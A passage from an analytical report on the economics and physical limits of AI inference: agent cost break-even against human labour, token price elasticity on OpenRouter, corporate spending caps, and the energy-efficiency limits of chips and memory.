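The models also give different predictions for high reliability. For an agent with a 27-hour horizon, a constant failure rate implies 99% success on tasks of about 23 minutes. With k at 0.6, tasks must be under two minutes for the same success rate. Agents may therefore be affordable for long jobs where an occasional failure is harmless well before they are reliable enough for short jobs where failure does harm.

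### Can cheaper tokens make up for failures?

*Agent Economics* (Stakenborg, 2026) uses the constant-rate model to argue that cheaper tokens would do little to extend the range of tasks for which agents make economic sense. It calculates that an agent with a five-hour horizon would need 65,536 attempts to complete an 80-hour job, at a cost of $124 million, compared with $12,000 for a person.

It is easier to test this claim by finding the task length at which an agent and a person cost the same. If the person earns w an hour, the costs are equal when 2^(t/h) = w/c, so

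break-even length = h × log₂(w/c)

At $5 and $120 an hour, the break-even length is about 4.6 times the horizon, or 9 hours for h = 2 and 124 hours for h = 27. Halving the agent's cost adds exactly h hours, which is 27 hours for the newer agent but only two for the older one, and the older agent's small gain supports Stakenborg's point. Price cuts therefore increase the break-even length more as reliability improves. With k at 0.6, the break-even length is 12.7 times the horizon, so both agents could take on much longer tasks.

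The formula also assumes a constant cost per hour of task, so it underestimates the cost of long jobs, where the agent has more history to reread at each step.

### Checking, partial work and giving up

The model leaves out the cost of finding out whether an attempt succeeded. If checking each attempt costs v, the constant-rate formula becomes

cost per success = (c × t + v) × 2^(t/h)

Suppose an engineer spends an hour, worth $120, checking each attempt at the 16-hour task. With a 27-hour horizon, this raises the cost from $121 to $302. Checking accounts for 60% of the new total, so cutting the price of tokens tenfold would reduce that total by only 36%. With a two-hour horizon, the engineer would have to check 256 attempts, and the total would exceed $51,000.

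The model makes agents look worse than they are because it restarts the task from scratch after each failure, while software projects often have tests that can catch a mistake early. Suppose an agent with a two-hour horizon splits the 16-hour task into eight two-hour pieces and checks each one before continuing. Each piece takes two attempts on average, so the attempts cost $160 in total instead of $20,500. If each check costs $10, the 16 checks add $160. This works only if the task divides cleanly and the checks catch the mistakes that matter.

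Retries aren't independent either, because agents fail at some tasks every time. Instead of paying for 256 attempts, a sensible buyer could let the agent try once, check the result and give the job to a person if it failed. With the same one-hour check, the expected cost of the 16-hour task would be about $850 for the agent with a 27-hour horizon, less than half the cost of using a person from the start. For the agent with a two-hour horizon, it would be about $2,110, or about $190 more than using a person from the start.

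## Do cheaper tokens reduce total use and spending?

As tokens have become cheaper, people have bought so many more of them that total spending has risen. *State of AI 2026* (2026), the annual report of the model marketplace OpenRouter, found that the average price per token fell 84% between early January and late November 2026. By the end of that period, customers were using 52 times as many paid tokens as at the start and spending 8.4 times as much. But spending had almost stopped growing by November, and most of the fall in the average price came from changes in what customers bought, so lower prices may have caused only part of the growth.

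### The rebound effect

When a product takes fewer resources to make, people tend to use more of the product, which cancels some of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. Suppose a new chip halves the electricity needed for each token. If people use the same number of tokens, electricity use falls by half. If they use 50% more tokens, it falls by only a quarter, so the rebound cancels half the saving. If they use three times as many tokens as before, electricity use rises by 50%.

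The last case is known as the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons. In 1865 he argued that more efficient steam engines wouldn't protect England's shrinking coal supplies. Newport explains in *The Dark Side of the Jevons Paradox* that Jevons expected people to find more uses for the better engines.

Total spending rises when use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. Price elasticity measures this:

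elasticity = ln(factor by which use grows) / ln(factor by which the price falls)

If the price halves and use doubles, the elasticity is 1 and spending stays the same. If the elasticity is above 1, spending rises as the price falls, and if it is below 1, spending drops. Percentages can be misleading because a 39% fall in price and a 64% rise in use leave spending almost unchanged (0.61 × 1.64 is about 1).

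### The November 2026 figures

Paid token use rose 79% from October to November 2026, while the average price fell 39%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Multiplying 1.79 by 0.61 gives a 9% rise in spending, which is consistent with the published 8%, given rounding. Dividing the log change in use by the size of the log change in price (0.582/0.494) gives an elasticity of about 1.2.

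EconoTimes doesn't name the publisher of these figures, but it is probably the bank JPMorgan, which tracks OpenRouter's data. JPMorgan's September report, summarised by 赵 in *AI需求分化*, covers the same unusual combination of token use, average token prices, chip rents and memory prices. The table uses figures from both articles, with the July and August prices calculated from use and spending.

| Month in 2026 | Token use | Average price | Spending | Implied elasticity |
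|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | +18% | −9% | +7% | 1.7 |
| August | +47% | −27% | +7% | 1.2 |
| September | +71% | −25% | +28% | 1.9 |
| November | +79% | −39% | +8% | 1.2 |

Customers' sensitivity to price is unlikely to change this much from month to month, so the formula must be picking up other changes too.

### How the average can fall without a price cut

A shift towards cheaper models would produce the same figures. ifanr's *人类已经不是 AI 最大的用户* (2026) reports that OpenRouter customers pay an average of $0.59 per million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 and about $0.02 for DeepSeek's small model, V4.1 Flash 1017. Suppose customers buy 31 million Opus tokens and 69 million DeepSeek tokens in October, for $19.67. In November they buy the same amounts plus another 79 million DeepSeek tokens, for $21.25. Use rises 79%, the average price falls 40% and spending rises 8%, although neither model's price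 has changed.

Something like this seems to have happened. That one DeepSeek model handled 100 trillion of the 252 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the last full week of November, according to *是美国的11.9倍！中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%* (宋, 2026). Tencent's Hy4 Flash, another cheap model, came second after being out for only a week.

List prices changed much less. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) recorded them daily and found that 83% of paid models kept the same price all month. The rest had 129 price cuts and 123 rises. This count gives every model equal weight, so a cut to one popular model could still have lowered the average. In September, for example, JPMorgan attributed part of the fall in the average to price cuts on existing models, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

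Moving to a cheaper model can itself be a response to price. If a company gives an agent a job only because DeepSeek can do it for a few cents, the extra tokens are a true rebound. But the company might have paid last year's price too if it is using the agent because models have become good enough for the job. The elasticity formula counts the extra tokens in both cases.

Caching also lowers the average price per token. OpenRouter's customers pay nearly 8 times as much for a new input token as for a cached one, and 28 times as much for an output token. Suppose the prices per million tokens are $0.05 for cached input, $0.40 for new input and $1.40 for output. A customer who uses a chatbot buys 9 million new input tokens and 1 million output tokens a month, for $5.00. The customer then adds an agent that reads 81 million cached tokens and 8 million new ones and writes 1 million, for another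 $8.65 a month. Total use rises tenfold, spending rises 2.7-fold and the average price falls 73%. The formula gives an elasticity of about 1.8, but again none of the three prices has changed.

OpenRouter estimated how much each kind of change contributed to the 84% price fall. Because the effects multiply, the size of each one depends on the order in which they are counted, so OpenRouter used a method called Shapley decomposition, which averages over every possible order. 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) gives the results:

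| Cause | Contribution to the 84% fall |
|---|---|
| More cached input | 33 points |
| Shift to cheaper open-weight models | 28 points |
| Larger share of input tokens | 16 points |
| New models with lower launch prices | about 3 points |

The small contribution from new models is consistent with the rapid fall in the cost of a fixed level of ability, because a better model at the same price per token doesn't lower the average price. And when a customer replaces an expensive closed model with a cheap open-weight one, the saving counts under the second cause.

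Prices fell much less for people using chatbots than for agents. Between the weeks of 5 January and 9 November, the average price fell from $0.82 to $0.41 per million tokens for accounts that OpenRouter classifies as human, and from $1.00 to $0.12 for those it classifies as agents.

### Has spending stopped growing?

OpenRouter's own measure of elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth (through mid-November), according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). Taken literally, 5.5 would mean that a 10% price cut raised use by 78%. More likely, agents became much more useful that spring, and people would have used them more at any price.

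In the latest four weeks of that data, token use rose 39% while spending didn't grow. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, sees this as a challenge to the idea that lower prices pay for themselves through higher use. The elasticity is approaching 1, though he describes it as falling closer to zero. At zero, a price cut would not increase token use, but use on OpenRouter is still growing quickly.

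The plateau on OpenRouter may not reflect the whole market, because the data leave out subscriptions and direct purchases from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. JPMorgan's figures come from the same platform, so they don't independently confirm the slowdown. Chip rents rose in November, which suggests that demand for computing was still strong.

Other data show faster growth in spending, though over different periods. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, reports that business customers of the payments company Ramp used 11.1 times as many tokens but spent only 4.7 times as much, while prices fell 43%. By those figures, the average price per token fell 58%, so the 43% must measure something slightly different. Tunguz also notes that Anthropic's sales grew 13.6-fold, according to its filing to go public.

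### Google's token counts

Google says it processed about 480 trillion tokens a month in May 2025 and 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, a 6.7-fold increase. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* reports that the monthly total reached 980 trillion in June 2025 and passed 1.3 quadrillion that autumn. It therefore doubled in about a month, then grew another 3.3-fold over the next eleven months.

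These totals are a poor measure of how much useful work AI does. According to The Decoder, the main cause of the growth in 2025 was probably Google's move to reasoning models. It cites an analysis in which Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens per request as the previous version. If every user moved to a model like that and asked the same questions as before, Google's total would rise about 17-fold, but any improvement in the answers would probably be smaller.

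Agents further increase token use because they reread their own history at each step. More efficient models reduce it. For example, a company that replaced o4-mini with GPT-5.2 for hard mathematics could solve as many problems with about an eighth of the output tokens.

Token counts don't measure computation well either. A token from a small model counts the same as one from a model that needs 50 times as much arithmetic, and a cached input token takes much less computation than a new one.

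*Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) points out that Google's token volume grew 330-fold in two years while prices fell almost as fast, and argues that cheaper tokens alone therefore won't increase AI revenue. That would imply an elasticity of about 1. But Google's total also includes tokens from its own products, many of which users don't pay for by the token, so we can't estimate its AI revenue by multiplying its tokens by a market price.

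### From "tokenmaxxing" to spending caps

Early in 2026, some technology companies encouraged staff to use as many tokens as possible, a practice known as tokenmaxxing. Some even monitored each employee's token use, according to a June opinion article in The Straits Times, *Goodbye to tokenmaxxing and hello to token efficiency* (2026). The idea was that heavy users would find the best ways to work with AI. But a target for token use also rewards employees for running an agent on a job that doesn't need one, or choosing the longest reasoning setting when a shorter one would do.

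Companies' AI bills grew faster than planned. Uber reported in May that it had spent its 2026 AI budget in four months. It then set limits on AI use, as did Amazon, Meta and Walmart. The Straits Times expects many companies to reserve expensive models for planning and difficult code, and to use cheaper Chinese models for routine work such as summaries and translation. OpenRouter suggests that tighter cost control may also explain why spending on its platform has lagged behind use since October.

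A spending cap can restrict the engineers who spend the least per task. Suppose one engineer spends $50 on agents that complete ten tasks, while another spends $20 on agents that complete two. A $30 cap would restrict only the first engineer, even though their tasks cost $5 each and the second engineer's cost $10. Tracking the cost per completed task would avoid this, but the company would have to record which tasks succeeded and include the time employees spent checking them.

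There is little direct evidence on whether the spending paid off. Uber's overrun shows that its staff used more AI than managers expected, but The Straits Times doesn't report what Uber got for the money.

Customers' choices provide some indirect evidence. According to ifanr, Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for 3.5% of the tokens used for software development on OpenRouter in October and November, but 27% of the spending. DeepSeek's model cost about a thirtieth as much per token. Customers can easily switch between the two, so those who stayed with Opus presumably thought it was worth the extra money. They could be wrong, especially if they don't measure results, and their buying decisions can't show whether AI raised a company's profits. An employee with a token target also has a reason to buy tokens that produce nothing useful.

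### Gartner's forecast for 2030

In March 2026 the research company Gartner (2026) predicted that running a model with a trillion parameters would cost providers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025. It expects the savings to come from better chips and data centres, more efficient model designs, fuller use of chips, more hardware built specifically for inference, and running some applications on users' own devices.

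Gartner's forecast of a 90% fall over five years works out to about 1.6-fold a year, much slower than the 5- to 13-fold annual fall in the cost of a fixed benchmark score. This is partly because Gartner holds model size constant, so its forecast leaves out the savings from replacing a trillion-parameter model with a smaller one that is just as good.

Even for a fixed size, the forecast looks cautious. Microsoft reported a 1.9-fold yearly gain from software, and chip performance per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year. If both continued, costs would fall tenfold in a little over two years. But software gains that large may not last, and providers don't replace all their chips each year. Gartner calculated considerably higher costs for a realistic mix of old and new chips than for the newest chips alone.

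Gartner also expects providers to keep part of the saving. How much they can keep depends on competition, which should be strongest for open-weight models. Yet ifanr reports that 50 companies serve DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 on OpenRouter at prices ranging from $0.0064 to $0.107 per million tokens, a 17-fold difference. OpenRouter says this is because customers also care about speed, reliability and how often a provider's cache works. A company with a closed model that nobody else can match can more easily keep its prices high as its costs fall.

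The other reason is that customers will want more demanding work from AI. Gartner estimates that agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a standard chatbot. If the price per token fell tenfold and a customer replaced a chatbot with an agent, each task would cost between half and three times as much as before. The range could be much wider, because coding agents can use over a thousand times as many tokens as a chat about code, though most of those tokens are cheap cached input.

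Gartner expects token use to grow faster than costs fall, so total spending on inference would rise. That requires an elasticity above 1, and OpenRouter's measure was only slightly above that in November. But the measure reflects new uses as well as lower prices, so total spending could start growing quickly again without further price cuts if agents become able to do more kinds of work.

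## How far away are the physical limits?

The best available estimate is that conventional silicon could become roughly 150 to 300 times as energy-efficient as today's AI chips, which would take 15 years or more at the usual rate of improvement. The thermodynamic minimum is millions of times less energy than chips use now. But both estimates cover only arithmetic. Inference also uses a lot of energy to move data, and known designs are expected to save much less there.

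### Landauer's limit

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing information releases heat. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin). Erasing the bit sets it to 0 whatever it was before, so its entropy falls to zero. Total entropy can't decrease, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the bit loses. At temperature T, they do this by absorbing heat of at least

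E = kT ln 2

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. A joule is therefore enough for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

The limit on arithmetic depends on how many bits each operation erases. In their Forethought research note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) assume ten. Combining two eight-bit numbers into one erases at least eight bits, and they allow a little more for intermediate steps. That gives a limit of about 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, roughly three million times their estimate of 10^13 for current chips.

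Ordinary circuits can't get close to this. They erase bits at almost every step of a calculation, and a bit stored with only the minimum energy would flip at random too often to be useful.

### The limit for conventional silicon

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates a nearer limit. CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all current processors. Its energy use comes mainly from switching transistors on and off, charging and discharging wires, and a little current leaking through transistors that are off.

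Leakage turns out to be negligible. In a chip with 80 billion transistors of an older type, it would waste 520 watts, but modern fin-shaped transistors reduce this to about 0.01 watts. The energy per operation is then

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

| Symbol | Meaning | Range at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Q | Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules |
| N | Transistors switched, and wires charged, per four-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 |
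| C | Capacitance of the wire, or the charge it holds per volt, for each metre | 20 to 200 picofarads |
| L | Average length of a wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| V | Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

At the logarithmic midpoint of each range, a four-bit operation uses 5.2 × 10^-17 joules for switching and 5.5 × 10^-17 for the wires, which allows about 9 × 10^15 operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew random values from the ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15. Their estimate is lower because the larger of the two energies dominates the total in each draw.

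A multiplication circuit grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation takes about 16 times as much energy as a four-bit one. That puts the limit at 290 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, 207 times what Nvidia's H100 chip achieved. Ho and colleagues give an uncertainty range of 50 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

The estimate assumes that voltages will fall well below today's level of about 0.7 volts. But *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) reports that voltage has effectively stopped falling and that the remaining gains come from smaller capacitance. If voltage stays at 0.6 volts, the mid-range calculation allows only 2.6 × 10^15 operations, less than a third as many as at the lower voltages it assumes.

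Others think the limit is much closer. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the minimum energy for CMOS at around 100 femtojoules per operation (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), while Ho and colleagues' central estimate is 3.4 femtojoules for 16-bit numbers. The 100-femtojoule minimum can't apply to every kind of operation, because Nvidia's new Rubin chip already uses about 66 femtojoules for a four-bit one. At 16 bits, Rubin uses about 575 femtojoules, so a minimum of 100 would leave less than a sixfold gain in efficiency.

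### How many years are left?

The table gives efficiency in trillions of operations per joule for the H100, which came out in 2022, and Rubin, which came out in 2026. It combines speeds published by Nvidia with a power rating of 2.3 kilowatts for Rubin from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*. At the 1.8 kilowatts Nvidia first announced, Rubin would be 28% more efficient than shown.

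| Number format | H100 | Rubin | Gain | Estimated limit | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.2-fold | 290 | 170-fold |
| 8-bit | 2.8 | 7.6 | 2.7-fold | 1,200 | 150-fold |
| 4-bit | Not supported | 15 | – | 4,700 | 310-fold |

Chips have barely moved towards the limit when measured on 16-bit arithmetic, as Ho and colleagues did. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) notes that Rubin isn't strictly more efficient than the previous generation, Blackwell, because it uses so much more power.

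Designers have concentrated on lower precision instead. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Nvidia described narrower number formats and skipping near-zero values as its main ways to get more from each chip. Moving from eight-bit arithmetic on an H100 to four-bit on Rubin gives a 5.4-fold gain in four years, or 52% a year. At a constant eight bits, the gain was 28% a year. Precision can be halved only twice more, so the 28% rate is a better guide to the long run.

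The time left is

years = ln(room left)/ln(yearly gain)

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the long-run rate for the best chips. At that rate, a 150-fold gain would take 15 years and a 310-fold gain would take 17. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that efficiency doubled only every three years, in which case the same gains would take 22 to 25 years.

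The uncertainty about the limit itself matters more. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, eight-bit chips would reach a limit of 50 times the efficiency of an H100 in about nine years, after a further 19-fold gain. They would take about 18 years to reach a limit of 1,000 times.

The cost of computing could keep falling after that, because electricity is a small part of it. Ho and colleagues calculate that running an H100 for five years uses about $3,000 of electricity, while the chip cost $30,000. The two costs would be equal only if chips became about ten times cheaper.

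### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

Ho and colleagues' limit includes only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit, but a model's weights must be fetched from separate memory chips. By their figures, a 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules, while reading a single bit from memory takes about 5,000, so fetching a 16-bit number takes over 500 times as much energy as using it once.

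The difference comes mostly from distance, because charging a wire takes energy in proportion to its length. A wire between neighbouring transistors is about 240 nanometres long, so moving a bit across one centimetre of chip means charging about 42,000 times as much wire. A bit from another chip also has to pass through larger connections.

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives an even larger gap. It puts reading 64 bits from memory at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules and an operation at a few picojoules (a picojoule is 1,000 femtojoules). Those figures describe a much older generation of chips. The latest high-bandwidth memory, HBM4, needs only about 3 picojoules per bit, or about 190 for 64 bits, based on the power and speed that Ma and Patterson list for it.

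At that rate, reading the 100 gigabytes of weights in the earlier example takes about 2.4 joules. The arithmetic for one token takes 0.03 joules at 150 femtojoules per operation. For a lone user, reading the weights takes 80 times as much energy as the arithmetic.

In a batch of 64 users, the energy spent reading memory falls to 0.038 joules per token. If arithmetic then became 150 times as efficient and memory did not improve, the total energy per token would fall by only 44%, from 0.068 to 0.038 joules. Arithmetic would account for a larger share of the energy in larger batches and a smaller share with long contexts.

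Memory speed is also falling further behind arithmetic speed. From Blackwell to Rubin, memory bandwidth rose 2.4-fold, while four-bit arithmetic speed rose 3.5-fold. The delay before data starts to arrive hasn't improved, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. High-bandwidth memory also doesn't get cheaper the way other components do. Ma and Patterson found that its price per gigabyte rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, because taller stacks of memory chips are harder to make. The price of ordinary server memory fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025. Ma and Patterson expect the two prices to keep diverging after the current memory shortage ends.

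Better system design can still raise efficiency quickly, because much of the energy goes into things other than arithmetic. Nvidia says Rubin produces up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell on one large model, although Rubin's four-bit arithmetic is only about 1.5 times as efficient. The rest of the gain must come from faster memory, better software and better connections between chips. The tenfold figure applies to conditions that favour Rubin, and Nvidia says its figures are subject to change.

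### Redesigning memory

Ma and Patterson, both at Google, suggest four directions for research.

**High-bandwidth flash** would stack flash memory, the kind used in solid-state drives, beside the processor. One stack could hold 512 gigabytes, compared with 48 for a stack of HBM4, and be read equally fast. A model with a trillion four-bit parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes, so it would fit in one stack of flash instead of eleven stacks of HBM4. If the model used 32 billion parameters per token, the chip would read 16 gigabytes per token, which would take about 10 milliseconds.

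Flash has serious drawbacks, though. It wears out with repeated writing, so it can hold the weights but not the KV cache. It also takes microseconds to respond, reads data in large blocks and may use up to twice as much power as HBM4 for the same bandwidth. It would let large models run on fewer chips, but wouldn't reduce the energy needed to read each byte.

**Processing near memory** places small processors close to the memory chips and delivers 2 to 5 times as much bandwidth per watt. Putting the processors inside the memory chips would deliver 5 to 10 times as much, and Samsung and SK Hynix have built such chips. But software would have to split a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely need to communicate. The pieces can be hundreds of times larger when the processors are on separate chips, so Ma and Patterson prefer that option for data centres, even though it is less efficient.

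**Stacking processors and memory vertically** replaces connections along a chip's edge with many short vertical ones. Adding processors to the bottom layer of an existing memory stack would keep the same bandwidth and use a third to half as much power. The main problem is heat, since a stack has less surface through which to shed it. Decode needs relatively little arithmetic, so the processors could run slowly to stay cool.

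**Faster connections between chips** would reduce delays when several chips share one model. A network could link more chips directly or combine their results in transit. If a message arrives late, the system might use an older result, provided the answer remains good enough.

These proposals would make reading data in a data centre perhaps two to five times as efficient. That is a much smaller improvement than the one estimated to be possible in arithmetic, but it applies to a bigger share of the energy. In the batch of 64, a fivefold improvement in memory alone would cut total energy use by 45%, about as much as the 150-fold improvement in arithmetic. Both together would cut it by 89%.

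### Wafer-scale chips and fixed weights

Another approach is to avoid external memory. The American company Cerebras makes a single chip from a whole silicon wafer, which would normally yield dozens of chips, and fills it with fast on-chip memory. In August 2026 a limited group of customers began using GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports speeds of up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the speed of the standard service.

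OpenAI gives no figures for energy or cost, so the speed alone doesn't show that the chips are more efficient. Ma and Patterson point out that language models soon outgrew the memory on these chips, so both Cerebras and Groq, which took a similar approach, had to add external memory. Ordinary chips can also get much faster with better software. SemiAnalysis reports up to 500 tokens a second for one user from a 744-billion-parameter model on a single server with Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

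Nvidia now sells racks of Groq chips to work alongside Rubin. It projects that the combination will process up to 35 times as many tokens per megawatt on trillion-parameter models, but this is the seller's own forecast for its most favourable case.

A more extreme design builds the weights into the chip permanently. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang et al., 2026) describes the HC1, a chip from the start-up Taalas that can run only Llama 3.1 8B. It reportedly produces about 10,000 tokens a second for each user, roughly ten times as fast as ordinary chips, and uses about a tenth of the power. A research design that stores weights in the pattern of a chip's metal wiring is predicted, from calculations, to be 1,000 times as efficient.

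A chip with fixed weights still uses energy on the KV cache, which changes with every conversation. If reading weights takes 60% of a chip's energy, eliminating those reads would make it at most 2.5 times as efficient. The savings should therefore be largest for small models, such as the one on the HC1, with short prompts, and smaller for agents.

A fixed chip also becomes obsolete when its model does. Wright and colleagues think companies could make new chips about once a year, in step with new models. But leading models on OpenRouter lose half their share of revenue within about twelve weeks, so a fixed chip may suit routine jobs better than the most demanding ones.

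### Analog and reversible computing

Analog chips represent numbers as physical quantities, such as currents. In one design, each weight is stored as the resistance of a tiny component. The current through it is the input voltage divided by the resistance, and currents that meet in a wire add up, so the chip multiplies and adds without fetching the weights. Analog chips have been difficult to scale up. Wright and colleagues report that the largest programmable ones hold fewer than 100 million parameters, so a trillion-parameter model would need more than 10,000 of them.

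Wright and colleagues propose fixed analog hardware, such as a block of glass whose internal structure performs the model's calculations by bending light. They support the proposal with rough calculations but haven't built such a device at the scale they propose. Patel and Singh judge that neither light-based chips nor chips modelled on neurons are ready for the largest models.

Thermodynamic computing uses random thermal motion as part of the calculation. *Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* (De, 2026) estimates a ten-million-fold energy saving for image generation. De tested the idea only in simulation, on a small model trained on handwritten digits. The system also needs an ordinary digital component to control what the analog part produces, and De estimates that this component does under 0.01% of the original model's work. If it did exactly 0.01% and ran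 on a standard chip, the saving couldn't exceed 10,000-fold, however efficient the analog part was.

Reversible computing could in principle beat Landauer's limit, which applies only when a computer erases information. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run each step backwards, then recovers most of the energy instead of losing it as heat. The circuit has to charge its wires slowly. If R is a wire's resistance, C its capacitance and t the time allowed, the loss is roughly

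energy lost = CV² × RC/t

Taking ten times as long therefore cuts the loss tenfold, but the same output then requires ten times as many chips. If each chip cost as much as an H100, ten would cost $300,000 and save about $2,700 of the $3,000 in electricity that one ordinary chip uses over five years. Reversible computing would make financial sense only if chips became far cheaper relative to power. Ho and colleagues exclude it from their limit because it is very hard to build in CMOS.

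| Design | Status | Gain in energy or speed |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer-scale chips | In limited service for GPT-5.6 Sol | Up to 14 times as fast |
| Groq chips with Rubin | On sale | Up to 35 times the tokens per megawatt, projected |
| Weights fixed in silicon | Chip unveiled, for an 8-billion-parameter model | About ten times less power |
| Weights fixed in metal wiring | Design | About 1,000-fold, predicted |
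| Programmable analog memory | Chips of under 100 million parameters | Unproven for large models |
| Thermodynamic computing | Simulation of a small image model | Ten-million-fold, theoretical |
| Reversible computing | Research | No fixed limit, at the cost of speed |

The proven gains are around tenfold and come with restrictions on speed, model size or flexibility. The larger ones exist only on paper.

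### Why some papers put the gap at 9 or 19 orders of magnitude

Estimates of the distance to the thermodynamic limit vary because they count different things. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) puts the gap at a factor of 5 × 10^19, or 19.7 orders of magnitude. It estimates that producing a token takes about 1.8 joules, while erasing the token's 12 bits of information takes at least 3.4 × 10^-20 joules.

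But they acknowledge that producing a token takes around 10^12 operations. At ten erasures per operation, that is 10^13 erasures rather than 12. Correcting for this removes almost 12 orders of magnitude from the gap. The remaining gap is larger than 6.5 orders of magnitude because 1.8 joules for 10^12 operations works out to only about 6 × 10^11 operations per joule, far below a chip's rated efficiency.

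| Part of the gap | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Erasures during the calculation, not just in the output | 11.9 |
| Actual efficiency below the chip's rating of 10^13 FLOP per joule | 1.3 |
| From that rating to Landauer's limit at ten erasures per FLOP | 6.5 |
| Total | 19.7 |

The gain in the top row would be available only to a reversible computer that did all the intermediate work without erasing anything. The second row is ordinary waste that better memory and software can reduce.

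De puts the gap at 9 orders of magnitude for image generation on thermodynamic hardware. The energy calculation assumes 128 physical units that each use about as much energy as random thermal motion provides, over 400 steps, rather than counting bit erasures. Comparing the total with a digital chip gives a gap of 13 orders. Allowing for conversion between analog and digital signals reduces it to 10, and De then gives a final figure of 7 without fully explaining the last step. None of these figures can be applied to a language model on conventional chips.

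### Forethought's estimates of the room left

Davidson and colleagues combined hardware limits with estimates for software and chip production. They measured all three in effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by how efficiently software uses it.

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude left | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 13 | Comparison with human learning |
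| Chip technology, conventional | About 2 | Ho and colleagues' 200-fold limit |
| Chip technology, all irreversible designs | About 6 | Landauer's limit |
| Chip production on Earth | About 5 | 100 times AI's share of electricity, and 3,000 times as much energy from solar power |

The total is about 24 orders of magnitude, using the larger chip figure. Capturing all the sun's energy in space would add nine more. Davidson and colleagues call the work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

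The production figure already needs updating. It is based on the assumption that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity and could one day use 10% to 30%. By the end of 2025, AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At full load, they would use nearly 1% of the world's electricity, which leaves room for AI's share to grow 12- to 35-fold instead of 100-fold.

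The software estimate is the largest and has the weakest support. Davidson and colleagues assumed that a person's lifetime of learning takes 10^24 FLOP, equivalent to a brain doing 10^15 operations a second for about 30 years. They also assumed that GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP to train, by extending the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each operation were equally useful in both cases, AI training would be 100,000 times less efficient than human learning, a gap of 5 orders of magnitude. They added 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for better data and algorithms than the brain has, and took the midpoint of the resulting range of 9 to 17.

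The 10^29 FLOP assumed for GPT-6 looks too high for current models. xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the most of any model whose training compute Epoch AI knew in mid-2026. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports, training runs would reach 10^29 FLOP in late 2028. Starting from Grok 4 reduces the gap with human learning from 5 orders of magnitude to 2.7, and the midpoint from 13 to about 11. These figures assume that Grok 4 matches human ability. If matching it takes a much larger training run, the gap is wider.

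The brain's computing power is uncertain too. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* estimates that the brain is 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude more efficient than current chips, which it assumes perform 10^12 FLOP per joule. A 20-watt brain would then perform 6 × 10^14 to 6 × 10^16 operations a second. At the top of that range, a lifetime of learning would take 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the room for software gains would shrink by nearly two more orders of magnitude. Counting only a lifetime may also make human learning look more efficient than it is, because people start with abilities that evolution gave them, while a model starts from random numbers.

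More than half of the 13 orders of magnitude comes from the assumed advantage over the brain. Davidson and colleagues cite a forthcoming estimate by Davidson for this advantage and give only a short explanation. Engineers could plausibly improve on the brain, which evolved under biological constraints and spends little time on focused study, but a range from 4 to 12 orders of magnitude is close to a guess.

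The figure also applies to training, not inference. For running a model, the same comparison shows no obvious room for efficiency gains. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion parameters per token, which takes about 32 billion FLOP. A brain that does 10^15 operations a second while its owner speaks at about four tokens a second uses 2.5 × 10^14 operations per token, almost 8,000 times as many. The brain is also seeing, moving and planning, so the comparison doesn't prove that the model is more efficient. But it does mean that we can't use human learning to estimate how much less compute an AI answer could take.

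## Which shortage would slow growth first: electricity, memory, chips or money?

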